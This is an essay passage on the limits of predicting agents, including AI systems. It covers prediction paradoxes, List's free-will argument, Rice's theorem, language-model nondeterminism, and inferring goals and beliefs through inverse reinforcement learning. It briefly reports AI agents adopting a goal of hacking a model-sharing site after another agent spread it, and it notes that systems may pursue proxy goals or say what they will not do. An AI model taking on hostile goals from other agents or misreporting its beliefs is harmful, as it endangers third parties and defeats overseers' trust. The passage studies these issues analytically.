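According to special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so information about distant events takes time to arrive. Suppose the predictor has to answer at 11:00 and the box acts at noon. Light from Jupiter takes roughly 35 to 50 minutes to reach us, so light from a flash near Jupiter at 10:50 would arrive too late for the predictor to use but early enough that it could affect the box before noon. However short the time between the prediction and the action, some events could affect the action that the predictor had no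 chance to observe before answering.

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that the predictor doesn't need knowledge. Suppose it has collected a vast number of facts about the state of the universe at some time, stops looking, and guesses that it has them all. The guess could be correct, in which case the predictor would have all the right information without knowing it, and we would still need to explain why it can't correctly predict the box.

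Dorst prefers the explanation in Ismael's earlier book, which depends on the Humean view of laws. On this view, laws summarise everything that ever happens, including what the box does, but don't make it happen. If the predictor calculates correctly from the right information about the past and its prediction about the box is still wrong, then the supposed laws it used were not a correct summary. Dorst acknowledges that this explanation works only if there are not yet any facts about the future when the predictor makes its prediction, and that many philosophers and physicists think there are.

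Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that we needn't deny that Laplace's intelligence could exist. They compare the paradox to someone who claims to predict correctly that you will have eggs tomorrow, and adds that hearing this will make you choose something else. We don't need physics to see that both claims can't be true. This seems enough to remove the contradiction. A predictor that always announces the truth can't meet a box that always does something other than what is announced, just as an unstoppable train can't meet an immovable wall. Dorst accepts that the meeting is logically impossible, but thinks we should still prefer a deeper explanation if we can find one.

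### Predictions that survive

The neighbour can still predict Ann by keeping his prediction secret, provided she can't work it out for herself. In Takács's example, someone predicts how Jacob will vote and posts the prediction to him, so that he reads it only after voting. Newcomb's predictor can also succeed because the player doesn't learn the prediction before choosing.

A prediction is harder to keep secret when the predictor acts on it. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver for collisions because of his terrible record. The driver can tell from the refusal that the agent expects another accident, and he may then drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong. Scriven advised predictors to save useful secret information until they have a lot to gain, since using it may give it away.

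Unspecific predictions can also come true after the agent hears them. If Ann has to choose one of ten restaurants, her neighbour can safely tell her that she will choose one of them. Scriven also thought he could be fairly confident that she won't choose the tenth, since this rules out only one option. But this is safe only if she just wants to falsify predictions of her exact choice. If she also wants to falsify the weaker prediction, and hears it, she can go to the tenth restaurant.

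A third person who knows that Ann always defies her neighbour can predict that she won't go where the neighbour said she would. If she is choosing among ten restaurants, this leaves nine possibilities, but if she has only two options, the third person can predict exactly what she will do. With enough options she could defy the third person as well, but she can't prove two neighbours wrong if one predicts that she will leave the house and the other predicts that she will stay.

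Most predictions about people's actions don't fail when those people hear them, because they don't want to defeat them. If the neighbour tells Ann that she will catch the six o'clock train, she will probably agree and put on her coat. Rummens and Cuypers think people reject a prediction when they have a reason to, such as when they learn that the predictor is trying to manipulate them. Some predictions even help make themselves true. In Ismael's *The Open Universe*, an influential analyst forecasts that a share price will rise, and the forecast drives it up.

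A forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of the forecast. Suppose 60% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a poll, but each percentage point above 50 in the published forecast costs her half a point, because some supporters turn to the underdog. A forecast of 60% would reduce her vote to 55%. To be right, the forecast, *p*, has to satisfy

*p* = 60 − 0.5 × (*p* − 50)

which gives about 56.7%. Herbert Simon showed that forecasts of this kind are possible in principle, even though voters read and respond to them.

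But Scriven pointed out that this doesn't always work. Suppose 52% of voters would support the candidate, but some of them want only to show support without putting her in office. If a forecaster publishes a prediction that she will win, these voters desert her and her share falls to 45%. If the forecaster predicts she will lose, they stay with her and she wins. No published forecast of the winner can be right, although none of the voters wants to prove the forecaster wrong.

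## Whether the limits hold for computer programs

A computer program is a list of instructions that fixes what the computer does next, given what it has stored and what it has just received. In many AI systems the program works with billions of parameters, which are numbers that developers set through training instead of choosing them one by one. Some programs also use random numbers. These usually come from a procedure that starts from one number, the seed, and calculates a random-looking series from it. If *f* is the program, θ its parameters, *x* its input and *s* its seed, then

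output = *f*(θ, *x*, *s*)

Together, the program, parameters, input and seed entail the output. Suppose a program doubles its input and adds 1. If a computer runs this program correctly on the input 7, the output must be 15, and any other result would contradict the claim that it ran correctly. By contrast, we could not deduce from Ann's desires and beliefs that she sets out.

A real computer can overheat or lose power, so to deduce what it will do we also need the premise that it runs the program correctly. This premise is fairly safe, partly because, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in *Intentional Systems* (1971), any events inside a digital computer that are undetermined at the quantum level cancel out instead of building up, unless someone has installed a device to amplify them. If someone has, we can count the device's readings as part of the input.

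Chisholm's agent causation can't occur in a computer that runs its program correctly, because each value the computer stores follows from earlier values and inputs. So his main reason for denying that desires and beliefs determine action doesn't seem to apply to programs. But the shorter argument, from distinct events, may still apply, because a program's having certain goals and beliefs can be distinct from its acting on them.

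### A delivery cart in two states

A program might steer a delivery cart through a hospital with the goal of getting a parcel to a ward as soon as possible. There are two routes, each made up of three corridors, and the program has stored how long each corridor takes. It adds up the times for both routes and chooses the faster one. However, the cart has to start moving within a fixed time, and when the processor is busy, the program can add up the times for only one route before then, so it takes that route.

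The program also counts how many times someone has switched the cart on. If the count is even, it starts with the north route, and if the count is odd, it starts with the south route. Here are two states of the program on equally busy days:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach the ward as soon as possible | Reach the ward as soon as possible |
| Stored times, north | 60, 90 and 50 seconds | 60, 90 and 50 seconds |
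| Stored times, south | 80, 70 and 90 seconds | 80, 70 and 90 seconds |
| Count | 6 | 7 |
| Action | Goes north | Goes south |

The goal, the beliefs about the corridors and the situation are the same in both states, but the actions differ. The north route takes 200 seconds and the south route 240, so the options aren't tied, unlike those of Reid's man with the shillings. In both states the stored times entail that the north route is faster, but in state B the program never derives this, much as Davidson's agent may never put a desire and a belief together.

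The count doesn't rank any outcomes, and on a quiet day the cart goes north whether the count is even or odd, so the count doesn't give the cart even a slight preference for one corridor. Calling it a desire anyway would make the claim that desires settle actions true only by definition.

The cart's action therefore follows from its mechanism description but not from its belief-desire description. Ann's case may be similar, with the practical difference that anyone who can read the cart's code can find the missing premises, which are the count and the rule for using it. A programmer could also remove the need for the count by giving the cart enough time to add up both routes. Its goal and beliefs, together with the premise that it takes the route with the lowest total, would then entail that it goes north. That premise is also in the code, but nobody has found a comparable rule for Ann.

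### Treating a machine as an agent

It may seem wrong to say that the cart has goals and beliefs at all, since it contains only numbers. Dennett's answer was to ask how we predict what such a machine will do. He described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move:

- From the **physical stance**, we start from the state of every part and apply the laws of nature. This would work in principle but would take an absurd amount of labour.
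- From the **design stance**, we follow the program's instructions and assume that nothing breaks.
- From the **intentional stance**, we assume that the computer has certain information and certain goals, and work out which move would be most rational given both.

Dennett wrote that the best chess computers of 1971 had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. He thought an opponent's best hope of winning was to treat the computer like an intelligent human player, and that anyone who refused would have to accept losing.

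For Dennett, an intentional system is anything whose behaviour we can explain and predict, at least sometimes, by attributing beliefs and desires to it. The predictions are the same whether we say the system has "beliefs" or "stored information". But when we predict from the intentional stance, we assume that the system is well designed for its goals, so we can't anticipate flaws in its design. We would predict that the cart goes north in both states, and we would be wrong about state B.

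The stance has become more useful as programs have begun to act for longer without supervision. In an example from *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an AI agent books the wrong flight, and even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

In later work, Dennett held that anything we can predict usefully and in detail from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. This seems to make agency depend on the observer. The philosopher Christian List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that if we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent, this is evidence that it is one, but not what makes it one. In the same way, the success of explanations that use gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

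On List's version, a belief-desire description of a program can be false even if it has predicted well so far. We can check the cart's description because a programmer wrote its goal into the code. When a program learned its parameters in training, nobody wrote its goals down, so researchers have to infer them.

### Open alternatives in a deterministic machine

List uses this approach to argue that an AI system could have free will. He requires that the system be an agent that acts on goals and beliefs, that it have alternatives to choose from, and that its goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does. The second requirement looks impossible for a deterministic program, because its present state allows only one next state.

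List answers with a simple model in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*. Each dot represents a complete state of a system, and a line connects it to the state that follows. The system is deterministic, so no line branches. A grid is then laid over the dots, and all the dots in one cell are treated as a single, less detailed state. Because two dots in the same cell may lead to dots in different cells, the history at this coarser level can leave more than one future open, even though the finer level is deterministic.

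In symbols, let *F*(*m*) be the detailed state that follows the detailed state *m*, and let *C*(*m*) be the cell that contains *m*. The cells that can follow a given cell *K* are

{ *C*(*F*(*m*)) : *C*(*m*) = *K* }

The system is deterministic at the coarse level only if this set has exactly one member for every cell. For the cart, let *K* contain every state with the goal, stored times and situation in the table. A count of 6 leads north and a count of 7 leads south, so the set for *K* has at least two members.

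List concludes that a system is deterministic or indeterministic only at a given level of description, not in itself. In *Agential possibilities* (2023), he argues that different sciences also use different notions of possibility. He thinks the notion relevant to what an agent can do comes from our best theories of agents, such as those in psychology and economics. These theories explain a choice by listing the agent's options, describing how the agent evaluates them, and showing why the agent picked one over the others. They could not do this if the agent had only one option.

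List also argues that an agent with alternatives can be predictable. For example, he dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink in restaurants. His friends can predict this, but only because they know his reasons, and he still has a choice each time. He also argues that open alternatives don't make an action random. Theories of choice distinguish between what an agent could choose and what it will choose, and an agent may choose the same option every time for good reasons.

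This example doesn't fit the model with the grid very well. If every detailed state in which List has his present tastes leads to a soft drink, then nothing branches at the coarse level either. He has alternatives only in the sense that alcoholic drinks are on the menu and a theory of his choice would include them among his options. Similarly, the cart on a quiet day compares two routes but takes the north one whatever its count is. The model shows that determinism at one level is compatible with branching at another, but List needs a further argument that the options in a theory of choice are real possibilities even when nothing branches. He bases that argument on the success of the theories that include those options.

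List doesn't intend the conclusion to cover every program that compares options. We can describe a chess computer as considering each legal move and picking the one with the highest score, but we can also describe it as a device that turns each position into one particular next position, without mentioning options or goals. List thinks the second description explains the computer's behaviour just as well and is in some ways simpler, so he sees no good reason to attribute free will to it. The same goes for a thermostat, and presumably for the cart. If an AI system were so complex that no such explanation was feasible, he would treat it as we treat people.

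This test is hard to apply. Every deterministic program turns one state into another, so the alternative description always exists, but people cannot always use it. Dennett thought that nobody could use it for the best chess computers of 1971. List notes that if we need the scoring rule to say which position comes next, we may not have removed choice from the description. The test is also in tension with his realism, because better tools for analysing programs could make a non-agential explanation feasible where none was before, without changing whether the program had alternatives. List could reply that the tools would change only our evidence.

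### Whether the openness is only ignorance

Many philosophers think that the alternatives in List's model merely reflect what the coarse description leaves out. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, imagine someone playing a video game in which several different strings of code can produce the same scene. As far as the player can tell, either of two scenes could come next. But the string that is running leads to only one of them, and if the player found this out, she would be right to conclude that she never had an alternative. Cyr and Gilley argue that the agents in List's model are in the same position, because the other actions would have followed only from underlying states that the agents were not in.

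On their view, List can keep the alternatives only by ignoring some facts about the past or the laws of nature when he asks what an agent could have done. Other compatibilists do this openly and defend it, whereas List claims to avoid the problem.

List replies that the objection only repeats that the system is deterministic at the detailed level, which he accepts. Calling it indeterministic at the coarse level means that its coarse state doesn't determine the next one, which is true whatever the details determine. He adds that we shouldn't assume that the most detailed level has priority, since there may be no such level. With Marcus Pivato, he showed that a system could have an endless series of levels that alternate between deterministic and indeterministic. This last point does little to support his case about the cart, because we know a level at which the cart's next state follows from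 its present one, whether or not there are further levels below.

Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, grants that the model is coherent but argues that it misses what worries people about determinism. Economists can explain choices without asking whether anyone deserves blame for them. The success of their theories therefore doesn't show that the alternatives they describe give people the control that responsibility requires. List holds that responsibility requires other things besides free will, including a capacity for moral thought, but this doesn't settle whether the alternatives he describes are enough for free will.

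Cyr and Gilley make the stronger argument about what the cart could have done. If its count is 7 and the processor is busy, it can go north only if something about its past or its program is different. But they allow that someone who knew only the psychological facts might be unable to predict the next action, and call this a limitation of the psychological level of description. Whether goals and beliefs entail an action depends on that limitation. We can therefore reject List's account of free will and still accept that a program's goals and beliefs may not determine its action.

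### Predicting the win but not the moves

Sometimes we know a program's goal and can read all its code, but still can't say what it will do next. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers knew it would try to win and had good reason to expect it to beat nearly anyone, but they could not have said in advance where it would move.

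The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this combination "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write a convincing story about a character far more intelligent than himself. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the argument. If you could always predict Deep Blue's move, you could play as well as it does by making that move yourself. So if you play worse than Deep Blue, you can't always predict its moves.

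An imaginary second program, RandomBlue, shows how we can be confident of the result without knowing the moves. At each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. You therefore have the same expectations about each program's next move, but you expect Deep Blue to do better over the whole game. Suppose that at each turn you give a total probability of 5% to moves that lose the game, because you can't see that they lose. Over 40 turns, RandomBlue has only about a 13% chance (0.95^40) of avoiding all such moves, while Deep Blue will almost certainly avoid them.

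A surprising move also has different implications depending on which program makes it. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should suspect that the move has a strength you missed, and expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you should expect to win sooner.

A belief-desire description can therefore be more useful for predicting what an agent will bring about than for predicting how. Ann's case is usually the reverse, since we were more confident that she would leave than that she would catch the train. But how well we can predict the outcome depends on how much better the agent is than whatever stands in its way. If Deep Blue plays an exact copy of itself, knowing that both want to win barely helps us predict which will.

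The argument shows only that a weaker player can't predict every move. Even a beginner can predict a move when only one is legal. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can surprise them by playing better. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim to predictions that people make without a machine's help. Anyone with a copy of Deep Blue, the same computer and the same settings could run it first to see its move, and could then play as well as Deep Blue by copying it.

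Chess has a finite number of positions, so its rules determine the best moves in each one, just as the definition of pi determines its digits. But nobody can do the calculation for the positions that matter. If several moves are equally good, even a perfect player's goal would not determine which one it chooses.

### What no general test can decide

We might also want to know whether a program will ever do a certain thing, such as send a password to a stranger. Rice's theorem, published by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, concerns such questions. It states that, for any non-trivial property of behaviour, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether the program has that property. A property of behaviour depends only on what the program outputs for each input and whether it ever stops. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

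The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. If there were such a procedure, we could write a program that takes the text of any program, uses the procedure to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then, like a contrapredictive agent, does the opposite of what was predicted. Given its own text, this program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible.

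Now suppose we had a procedure that always told us whether a program ever prints the word "launch". Take any program P and any input *x*, and write a new program Q with two instructions:

1. Run P on *x*, without printing anything.
2. Print "launch".

Q prints "launch" if and only if P stops. We could therefore use our procedure to determine whether P stops. Since P could be any program, this contradicts Turing's result. Rice's proof extends the argument to every other non-trivial property by replacing the second instruction.

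The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but we can often prove things about a particular program. For example, the cart's code has only two commands for choosing a route, so we can prove that it will never choose a third route. A procedure may also answer correctly for many programs if we let it say "don't know" about the rest. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as its length or whether it contains a certain instruction.

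We can also restrict ourselves to programs that are easier to check. If a program accepts only a finite number of inputs and always stops within a fixed number of steps, we can in principle decide any property of its behaviour by trying every input. A language model with fixed limits on the length of its inputs and answers is such a program, provided we also fix its random numbers or check every possible series of them. In practice, there are far too many inputs to try. If the model distinguishes 50,000 words and word-fragments, there are about 10^4699 different inputs that are exactly 1,000 of these long. This obstacle is separate from the theorem, which becomes relevant again if the model can write and run its own programs with no limit on time or memory.

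A program's code determines whether it would print "launch" on some input. Rice's theorem limits only the methods we can use to find out, so it is no evidence that the code leaves open what the program would do.

### Why a language model gives different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Levine explains that developers train it to predict the next token in a text. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The model's parameters and the text therefore determine these probabilities, but not which token is produced.

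Another part of the system chooses the token, usually by sampling, or picking one at random according to the probabilities. It then adds this token to the text and runs the model again. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. The probabilities are calculated with the logit formula, using the model's scores for tokens in place of utilities and 1 divided by the temperature in place of λ.

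Small chances of a less likely token add up over a long answer. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the chance that a 100-token answer consists only of most likely tokens is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Each token also becomes part of the input for every later step, so two answers that differ by one word early on may end up recommending different things. Someone who knew the seed and how the system used it could work out each choice, but users often don't see the seed.

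The same question can get different answers even when sampling is turned off and the system always picks the most likely token. Computers store most fractions only approximately and round after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In a common format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in that order gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one the system picks, and the rest of the answer may change with it.

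Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a language model 1,000 times to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, with sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The main cause was that a server processes requests from many users in groups, and the size of a group affects the order in which numbers are added. When they rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were the same.

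So the parameters, the question and the seed entail an answer only if we also specify exactly how the computer does its arithmetic. On a busy server, that can depend on how many other people are asking questions at the same time. Their requests can change the answer without changing the model's goal or its representation of Feynman, just as a bad night's sleep may change whether Ann leaves without changing what she wants or believes. But in the model's case, an engineer can find the cause and remove it.

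## Inferring an artificial agent's goals and beliefs from its behaviour

Chisholm argued that even someone who knew everything an agent wants and believes could not deduce what it will do. People predicting a trained AI system seldom know that much, and often have to infer its desires and beliefs from its behaviour. Its developers can't assume that it has the goal they intended, or even one that a person gave it. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and got that goal from another AI agent.

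*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. If a dog keeps returning to the bedroom and we are sure it wants food, we can infer that it believes there is food in the bedroom. With AI systems, we are often unsure of both the goal and the belief, and many combinations of the two would explain the same action.

Even if we know an agent's goal and have watched everything it does in its training environment, we may be unable to predict what it will do in a new one.

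### Agents with a causal world model

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent acts on a causal world model, a set of equations that give the value of each variable in the environment from its causes, some of which observers can't see. Statistics might show how often patients with low blood pressure recover, but a causal model also implies what would happen to them if someone raised their blood pressure. The agent's beliefs are the probabilities that follow from its model, such as a 0.8 probability that a treatment will work. The equations only have to match the agent's behaviour, and need not resemble anything inside it.

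The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility according to its model. It is *grounded* in an environment if, for every option, its model gives each observable outcome its true probability there. An agent with enough practice in an environment might come close to this. We can predict a grounded agent in its training environment, because we can observe the same probabilities and work out which option is best.

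Bellot and colleagues define two kinds of predictability for a new environment:

- An agent is **weakly predictable** if we can rule out at least one option, because some other option is better according to every world model that fits our observations.
- It is **strongly predictable** if we can rule out every option except one.

If an agent has only two options, we can predict its action by ruling one out. If it has more, ruling out one option (weak predictability) may still be all we need, provided that option is the dangerous one.

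### Two models of the same patients

In the main example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1, and its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. A patient's blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, affects recovery. Hidden factors such as fitness affect both blood pressure and recovery, and divide the patients into five equally common types that an observer can't tell apart.

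The table below shows whether each type recovers (1) or not (0) under treatment 0 and under treatment 1. The last two columns give two world models' predictions for patients whose blood pressure someone has fixed at 1.

| Type | Blood pressure in training | Recovery in training | Fixed at 1, first model | Fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
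| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In training, treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 cures 60%, so the system prefers treatment 1. Suppose it must now treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The drug makes no difference to types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. For the other three types, the training data include only outcomes at a blood pressure of 0.

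Under the first model, treatment 0 now has an expected value of 0.2 and treatment 1 has 0.8, so a system with that model will choose treatment 1. Under the second, treatment 0 has 0.8 and treatment 1 has 0.4, so a system with that model will choose treatment 0. Both models fit everything we observed in training.

The system need not favour treatment 1 just because every training patient with a blood pressure of 1 recovered with it and only half recovered with treatment 0. The hidden factors that gave those patients a blood pressure of 1 may also have affected how they responded to treatment, so other patients might respond differently even after a drug gives them the same blood pressure.

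### What behaviour can rule out

Theorem 1 in the paper compares the worst case for one option with the best case for another. Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of the patients, and grounding fixes what the system believes about them. It could believe anything about the other 60%. In the worst case for treatment 1, it believes that none of them would recover with it, which gives treatment 1 a value of 0.4. In the best case for treatment 0, it believes that they all would, which gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore at least

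0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

By the same reasoning, the advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is at least

0.2 − 1 = −0.8

We can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's minimum advantage is above zero. Both minimums are negative, so we can't rule out either treatment. Without the observations, each minimum would have been −1, so we did learn something from them. Theorem 1 also shows that no other analysis of the same observations could rule out more, because whenever this test doesn't rule out an option, some world model that fits the observations favours it.

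The result depends heavily on how common the new condition was in training. Suppose a proportion *p* of the training patients had a blood pressure of 1, and that, as before, all of them recovered with treatment 1 and half with treatment 0. The minimum advantage of treatment 1 is then

*p* − (0.5*p* + 1 − *p*) = 1.5*p* − 1

which is positive if *p* is more than two-thirds. With that many familiar patients, we could be certain that the system would choose treatment 1.

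Observing the agent in more environments can also narrow the bounds. Suppose the new hospital fixes every patient's blood pressure at 1 and puts them all on an exercise programme, and we have already observed the agent in a hospital with only the exercise programme. If 90% of the patients there had a blood pressure of 1, the agent's beliefs are undetermined for only the other 10%. Theorem 2 uses whichever environment gives the tightest limit for each treatment, so an extra environment never widens the bounds. However, the agent has to be grounded in that environment too.

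Theorem 3 covers the opposite situation, in which the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what. Everyone's blood pressure might have switched, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The training data would then cover no patient's condition, and the system could believe that the first treatment cures everyone and the second cures nobody, or the reverse. This makes the minimum advantage of each treatment −1, whatever we saw in training, so we can't rule out anything.

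Partial information about the change can restore some of the limits. For example, if both we and the system know that 90% of an older group of patients have a blood pressure of 1, the minimum advantage for those patients is −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0. These figures come from a fourth theorem, whose bounds may be looser than necessary.

Even in the training environment, some of a system's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour. Suppose 60% of women recover with a treatment. Bellot and colleagues show that a grounded system could hold any belief about how many of these same women would have recovered had they been men, from none to all. We therefore can't tell from its choices whether it believes it treats men and women fairly in this sense.

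### Imperfect agents and proxy goals

Real systems may be wrong about their training environment, choose carelessly or have a goal slightly different from the one we see. Bellot and colleagues recalculate the example for some of these cases:

| Assumption | Minimum advantage of treatment 1 | Minimum advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded, with a known goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
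| Proxy goal closely linked to recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Proxy goal with no known link to recovery | −1 | −1 |

A proxy goal is a goal the agent has learned to pursue instead of the intended one. For instance, the system might have formed its own notion of health. In the third row, a patient who recovers has at least a 90% chance of also counting as healthy by the system's notion. The bounds are wider than before but still informative. Without such a link, watching the system treat patients gives us no information about which treatment it will prefer after the change.

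An agent that maximises only approximately may ignore small differences between options. We can then rule out an option only if another option's minimum advantage over it is larger than the differences the agent ignores. If 70% of the training patients had a blood pressure of 1, treatment 1 would have a minimum advantage of 0.05. A perfect maximiser would therefore pick treatment 1, but a system that ignores differences below 0.1 might still pick treatment 0.

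### Why this is a limit on knowledge

In the example, the system's action always follows from its goal and its world model. If it has the first model, wants patients to recover and knows that the drug fixes their blood pressure at 1, it chooses treatment 1. The deduction works because Bellot and colleagues assume that the system maximises expected utility, and nobody could supply a premise of that kind for Ann. An observer who can't predict the system doesn't know which model it has, whereas Chisholm's predictor knows what the agent believes and still can't deduce what it will do.

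A real system could present both difficulties at once. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that developers might train a system never to take certain harmful actions, whatever their expected utility. Knowing the system's world model and goals would then not be enough to predict its choice.

There may also be no fact about exactly which beliefs a system has. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that many similar sets of beliefs might lead to identical predictions in every situation we care about. The two medical models, however, lead to different predictions about what the system will do. If we could safely give the system some patients who take the second drug, its first choice would show which model it has.

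### Many goals fit the same behaviour

So far we have known the system's goal and inferred its beliefs. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way of trying to infer the goal instead, using the agent's behaviour and a model of its environment. The goal is represented by a reward function, which scores how good each action is in each situation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and found that a large set of reward functions could make the same behaviour optimal.

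Some of these alternatives are trivial. As Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), any behaviour is optimal for an agent that gets the same reward for everything. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves behaviour unchanged, but this is as harmless as changing the scale of Ann's utilities.

Other alternative goals matter more because they fit the same behaviour but can lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose robot A gets 10 points for each parcel it delivers. Robot B gets these points too, plus 1 point for turning left at a certain junction, and loses 1 point whenever it leaves the lobby. The left turn is the only way into the lobby, and no parcel is addressed there. If later points count as much as immediate ones, the extra points cancel out on every delivery, so the robots have the same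 best routes and we can't tell which is which by watching them. If builders then move a wall so that the left turn leads to a storeroom, robot B gains a point for each left turn without losing it again, and may keep circling back to the junction.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much of the reward function remains unknown when an agent chooses by a version of the logit rule. With 10 situations and 4 options in each, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. We can observe how often the agent chooses each option, but the four frequencies in a situation must add up to 1, so only three are independent. That gives us 30 numbers from which to infer 40, so 10 remain free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that behaviour determines the reward function except for one free number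 in each situation.

Cao and colleagues also proved that we can recover all of an agent's rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them, if we see it act in sufficiently different environments, or in one environment under two different discount rates (how much less it values later rewards). More data without such variety doesn't help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the ambiguity that remains even with infinite data. According to *Learning from Failures* (2025), attempts to reconstruct the rewards used to train a language model have the same problem.

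We don't always need to find the true reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that every plausible candidate may lead to the same outcome in a given application. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that researchers inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. New trips on the same roads resemble old ones.

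### Agents that may not be rational

These methods assume that the agent chooses well, or at least makes mistakes in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explained behaviour by a reward function together with a planner, the process that turns the agent's rewards into actions, including its biases and mistakes. Any reward function then fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Ann's dash to the station could mean that she wants to catch the train and picks the best option, or that she wants to miss it and always picks the worst.

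When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and showed that some of the simplest explanations are useless. In one, Ann wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, each thing she does is rewarding to her because she does it. A short program can produce either explanation from a record of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a realistic explanation would need a longer program, because the program would have to specify her biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number affects the price she will pay for chocolate.

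The account in which Ann perversely wants to miss the train is about as simple as the sensible one, since we only have to reverse her wishes and her planner. Both accounts predict the same actions every evening, but the difference would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to do Ann a favour by holding the train. The useless explanations do limit prediction, because if all we know is that Ann wants to do whatever she does, we have no idea what she will do in a new situation.

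Observing her in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity, although it did for agents that choose by a known rule. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share such assumptions, because they often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. When a man walks into a glass door, for example, nobody infers that he wanted to hit it. But we learned to recognize mistakes by living among people, and an AI system may make different kinds of mistakes.

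### Giving the agent many goals

We can learn more about an agent's beliefs if we can choose its goals than if we only watch it pursue one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that if an agent accepts instructions and is competent at a wide range of tasks with several steps, we can work out an approximate model of its environment from its choices alone.

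Their method gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two ways. Suppose a robot can satisfy us by getting a sticky door open either at most 5 times in 10 tries or at least 6 times, and has to commit itself to one of these first. If it commits itself to 6 or more, it is acting as if the door opens more than half the time. By moving the dividing line, we can narrow down the probability. The error in each estimated probability *P* is at most

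√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

where *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If *P* is 0.5, *n* is 51 and δ is 0, the error is at most 0.1. The method reveals nothing about agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, because they can choose perfectly without knowing these probabilities. The original proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't.

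This might not tell us which treatment the medical system will choose. The method recovers how actions change the environment, but it doesn't always recover which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve every goal in a familiar environment without knowing which variable is the cause, although it needs to know this to cope with changes to the environment. Their method also recovers how the environment really works. To recover what the agent believes about it, we have to assume that the agent acts nearly as well as possible given its own beliefs.

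### Asking the agent

We could also ask the medical system what it expects to happen to patients who take the second drug. Bellot and colleagues exclude such answers from their analysis because a system may not do what it says. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied whether developers can train a system to report its beliefs honestly.

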